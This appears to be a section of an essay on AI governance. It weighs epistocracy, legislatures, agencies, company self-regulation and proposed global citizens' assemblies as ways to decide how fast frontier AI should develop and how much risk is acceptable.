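
### Should the people who know most decide?

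If voters know little about AI, perhaps people who know more should decide how much risk to accept, as well as judge how large it is. The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a general case for this in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares voters to jurors. It would be wrong to enforce a verdict if the jury had ignored the evidence and convicted the defendant out of prejudice, and he thinks people likewise have a right not to be governed by ignorant or irrational voters. Voters also have little reason to learn more, because one vote almost never changes an election.

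Brennan calls rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy" and considers several forms of it. A government could require voters to pass an exam, give extra votes to people who know more, or let a council of competent citizens veto laws. It could also choose voters by lottery and train them before they vote, which is similar to a citizens' assembly.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund rejects the traditional argument that experts should rule because they know more: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but that gives her no right to control his meals. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. He adds that educated people may share unnoticed biases, which could do more harm than their knowledge does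 good.

Brennan replies that he only needs to show that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others, not that experts have a right to rule. This is a better argument than the one Estlund attacked, but someone still has to decide who is incompetent, and people can reasonably disagree about that too.

Brennan's argument is strongest on questions of fact. A voter who ignores the evaluators' report and puts the chance of an attack at 50% could deprive other people of a useful product for no good reason. An exam could test whether he had read the report, but it could not show whether Anna or Ben is right about the value of a life. Experts disagree too. As many researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted faster development as wanted slower, so even a government of AI researchers would have to settle the question by voting.

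### Legislatures, agencies and companies

Elected legislators have the plainest answer to Estlund's question, because voters chose them and can remove them. In the United States, their difficulty is turning public opinion into law. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that in November Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin, who supports stronger rules, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes but that Congress would struggle to override a veto.

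The polls also show that people want rules, but not whether they would accept a 2% chance of an attack on a hospital in return for a given benefit. Legislators rarely set such figures themselves. They usually pass a general standard and leave the details to an agency.

Agencies therefore routinely make value judgements. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million when it assesses a safety rule. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents for someone living near a nuclear plant. The commissioners were unelected, but they published the figure, and Congress could overrule them. An AI agency would also have to put a value on preventing a death before it could do a break-even calculation for a review.

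Delegation may also be what people want. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI safeguards.

Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." An article in IPS Journal, a magazine on international politics, argues in response that governments should decide what an international AI body has to do and then give it the expertise and budget to do it. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed such an agency, with compulsory risk assessments before models are released. The article notes that governments created the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. It also suggests borrowing a rule from the treaty against bribery, under which members can approve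 an assessment of a country even if one of them objects. This rule would stop a single government from blocking a finding, but it wouldn't force a powerful government to comply with one.

Companies already decide most of these questions, and they can be more cautious than the law requires. Their customers can refuse a product they consider too risky, but the patients in the hospital cannot. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres describing "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports. Austin objects that no public agency will supervise it.

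Some proposals would give ordinary citizens control over some company decisions. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested adding a citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or replacing the board with one, according to Democracy Without Borders. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. After three months of training, they would choose three "constitutions", the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A company would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. Companies could give up the contracts instead, so the council would influence them without having legal power over them.

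### A global assembly on the pace of AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argue that a global assembly could help companies and governments slow AI down together.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI races between companies and between the United States and China to a "stag hunt". Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only when he stops trusting the others. In the AI races, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

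An example with invented numbers shows why trust matters so much. Suppose that going slowly together is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and going slowly while another company races is worth nothing. A company should then go slowly only if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will do the same is above 75%. If it has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of going slowly, the chance that all five will is only 59% (0.9^5), so it should race. Better reasons to trust one another would be enough to change this, without any punishment for racing.

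Landemore and Tang think that reassuring rivals takes both verification and a witness whom everyone believes. Embedded evaluators can help with verification, but they argue that these evaluators can't reassure rivals as long as the companies bring them in and set the risk thresholds. They think an assembly independent of companies and governments would be a more credible witness.

The argument depends on the players preferring a shared slowdown to winning. A government that would rather race alone while its rival goes slowly should race even if it trusts the rival completely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness cannot solve it without some penalty for racing. Landemore and Tang say that a lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. That is true for someone who takes the danger as seriously as they do, but many of the people who would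 have to slow down take it less seriously.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August, describes a broader consultation in three stages. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months. Participants would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, national and local assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, change or replace it.

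She admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models could distort what people tell them. The Economist found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. The companies would also control the first stage, which is hard to reconcile with the independent assembly that Landemore and Tang called for in their September essay.

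### What earlier assemblies achieved

Landemore (2023) cites an OECD count of nearly 600 cases in which randomly chosen citizens studied an issue and made recommendations. These cases show that such groups can do the work, but governments have varied widely in what they did with the recommendations.

Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion in a wide range of circumstances. Parliament called a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In France, 150 citizens worked on climate policy from October 2019 to June 2020 and made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, and the government and parliament weakened many others. In 2021, a global assembly of 100 people wrote a declaration on climate change, which organisers presented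 at that year's UN climate conference. Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) supports such assemblies but concedes that the declaration had no effect, for which it blames the politicians.

Taiwan's 2024 assembly on fraudulent adverts is the most encouraging case on AI. Criminals were using deepfakes of people such as Jensen Huang to promote scams. Tang explains that the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers and chose a group of 447 people that matched the population. Members worked in groups of about ten, and an idea could go forward only if the person proposing it persuaded the rest of the group. According to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, they proposed labelling unsigned adverts as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from deepfakes, and slowing down services that didn't comply. Tang reports that 85% of the members agreed with the package and the rest could accept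 it. Several parties in the legislature supported the resulting law, and adverts impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

These figures come from an organiser, and the fall in adverts shows at most that the law worked. Parliament might have passed a similar law without an assembly. Almost everyone dislikes being cheated, so the members mainly had to find a remedy, as the people in Pielke's building did. An assembly on the pace of AI, however, would have to choose between conflicting goals.

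AI companies have also consulted the public, though a company risks little by doing so if it is free to ignore the results. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them that was less biased in some respects than Anthropic's standard model. Meta organised online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022. But Landemore notes that a small team at Anthropic, with a few outside advisers, wrote the constitution the company published in January 2026.

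### Would an assembly be competent, fast and legitimate?

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) proposes dividing the work between assemblies and specialists, in response to critics who doubt that ordinary people can understand frontier AI well enough to judge it. It argues that assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should bear and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. Specialists should diagnose technical incidents, because that work requires speed and sometimes secret information. The residents who served on the Cambridge board showed that laypeople can also question experts and understand the answers.

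This division helps less with the pace of AI, because the right pace depends on forecasts as well as values. Someone who would accept a 1% risk but not a 10% one has to decide which experts to believe. Assembly members would face Goldman's problem, but with more time and help than most novices.

A citizens' assembly would also depend on whoever chose its questions and witnesses. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that outside a few countries, most assemblies would not raise AI safety on their own. Organisers would steer the result whether they put it on the agenda or left it off. The post also raises the concern that an assembly could be held too early. If a world assembly in the early 1970s had called climate change a long-term problem, politicians might still be citing its verdict. Letting members add questions and call some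 of their own witnesses would reduce the organisers' influence, and reconvening the assembly regularly would reduce the risk of relying on an outdated verdict.

An assembly could set risk limits in advance for officials to apply, so its slowness is a weaker objection than it looks. The French assembly took nine months, which would be far too long for a decision about one model. But unlike a test score, a limit on the risk a company may impose on bystanders doesn't go out of date when a new model appears.

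It is harder to establish who has the authority to decide. Expertise doesn't give anyone a right to rule the population, but neither does resembling it. Voters don't choose an assembly's members and cannot remove them. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, accuses her of trying to rescue the democratic idea "by wringing the democracy out of it".

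A small assembly can also get the public's view wrong by chance. Suppose that 48% of people would favour a pause in AI development if they had heard all the evidence. A perfectly random assembly of 100 would still have about a 31% chance of a majority for the pause. With 1,000 members, the chance would be about 10%. A small assembly's vote should therefore be treated as the public's judgement only if the majority is large.

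A global assembly of 100 would have one member for about every 80 million people. Americans would hold about 4 seats and Chinese citizens about 17. The US government already rejects a UN panel that only summarises research, so it seems very unlikely to accept limits set by this assembly.

Landemore compares the result of her consultation to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many states violate but which campaigners and governments still cite decades later. She doesn't expect the result to bind governments as a treaty would. This answers much of the objection about authority, because a body that only recommends doesn't need a right to rule. But influence that builds up over decades would come too late to set the pace of AI in the next few years.

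An assembly that checked whether companies were keeping a promise to slow down would need less authority but more technical help. A hundred laypeople could not tell this from a model's training records, so they would have to rely on evaluators. An assembly could improve on the present arrangement by hiring the evaluators and setting the thresholds itself. It would then need money and access to the models, and companies could refuse that access unless governments forced them to grant it.
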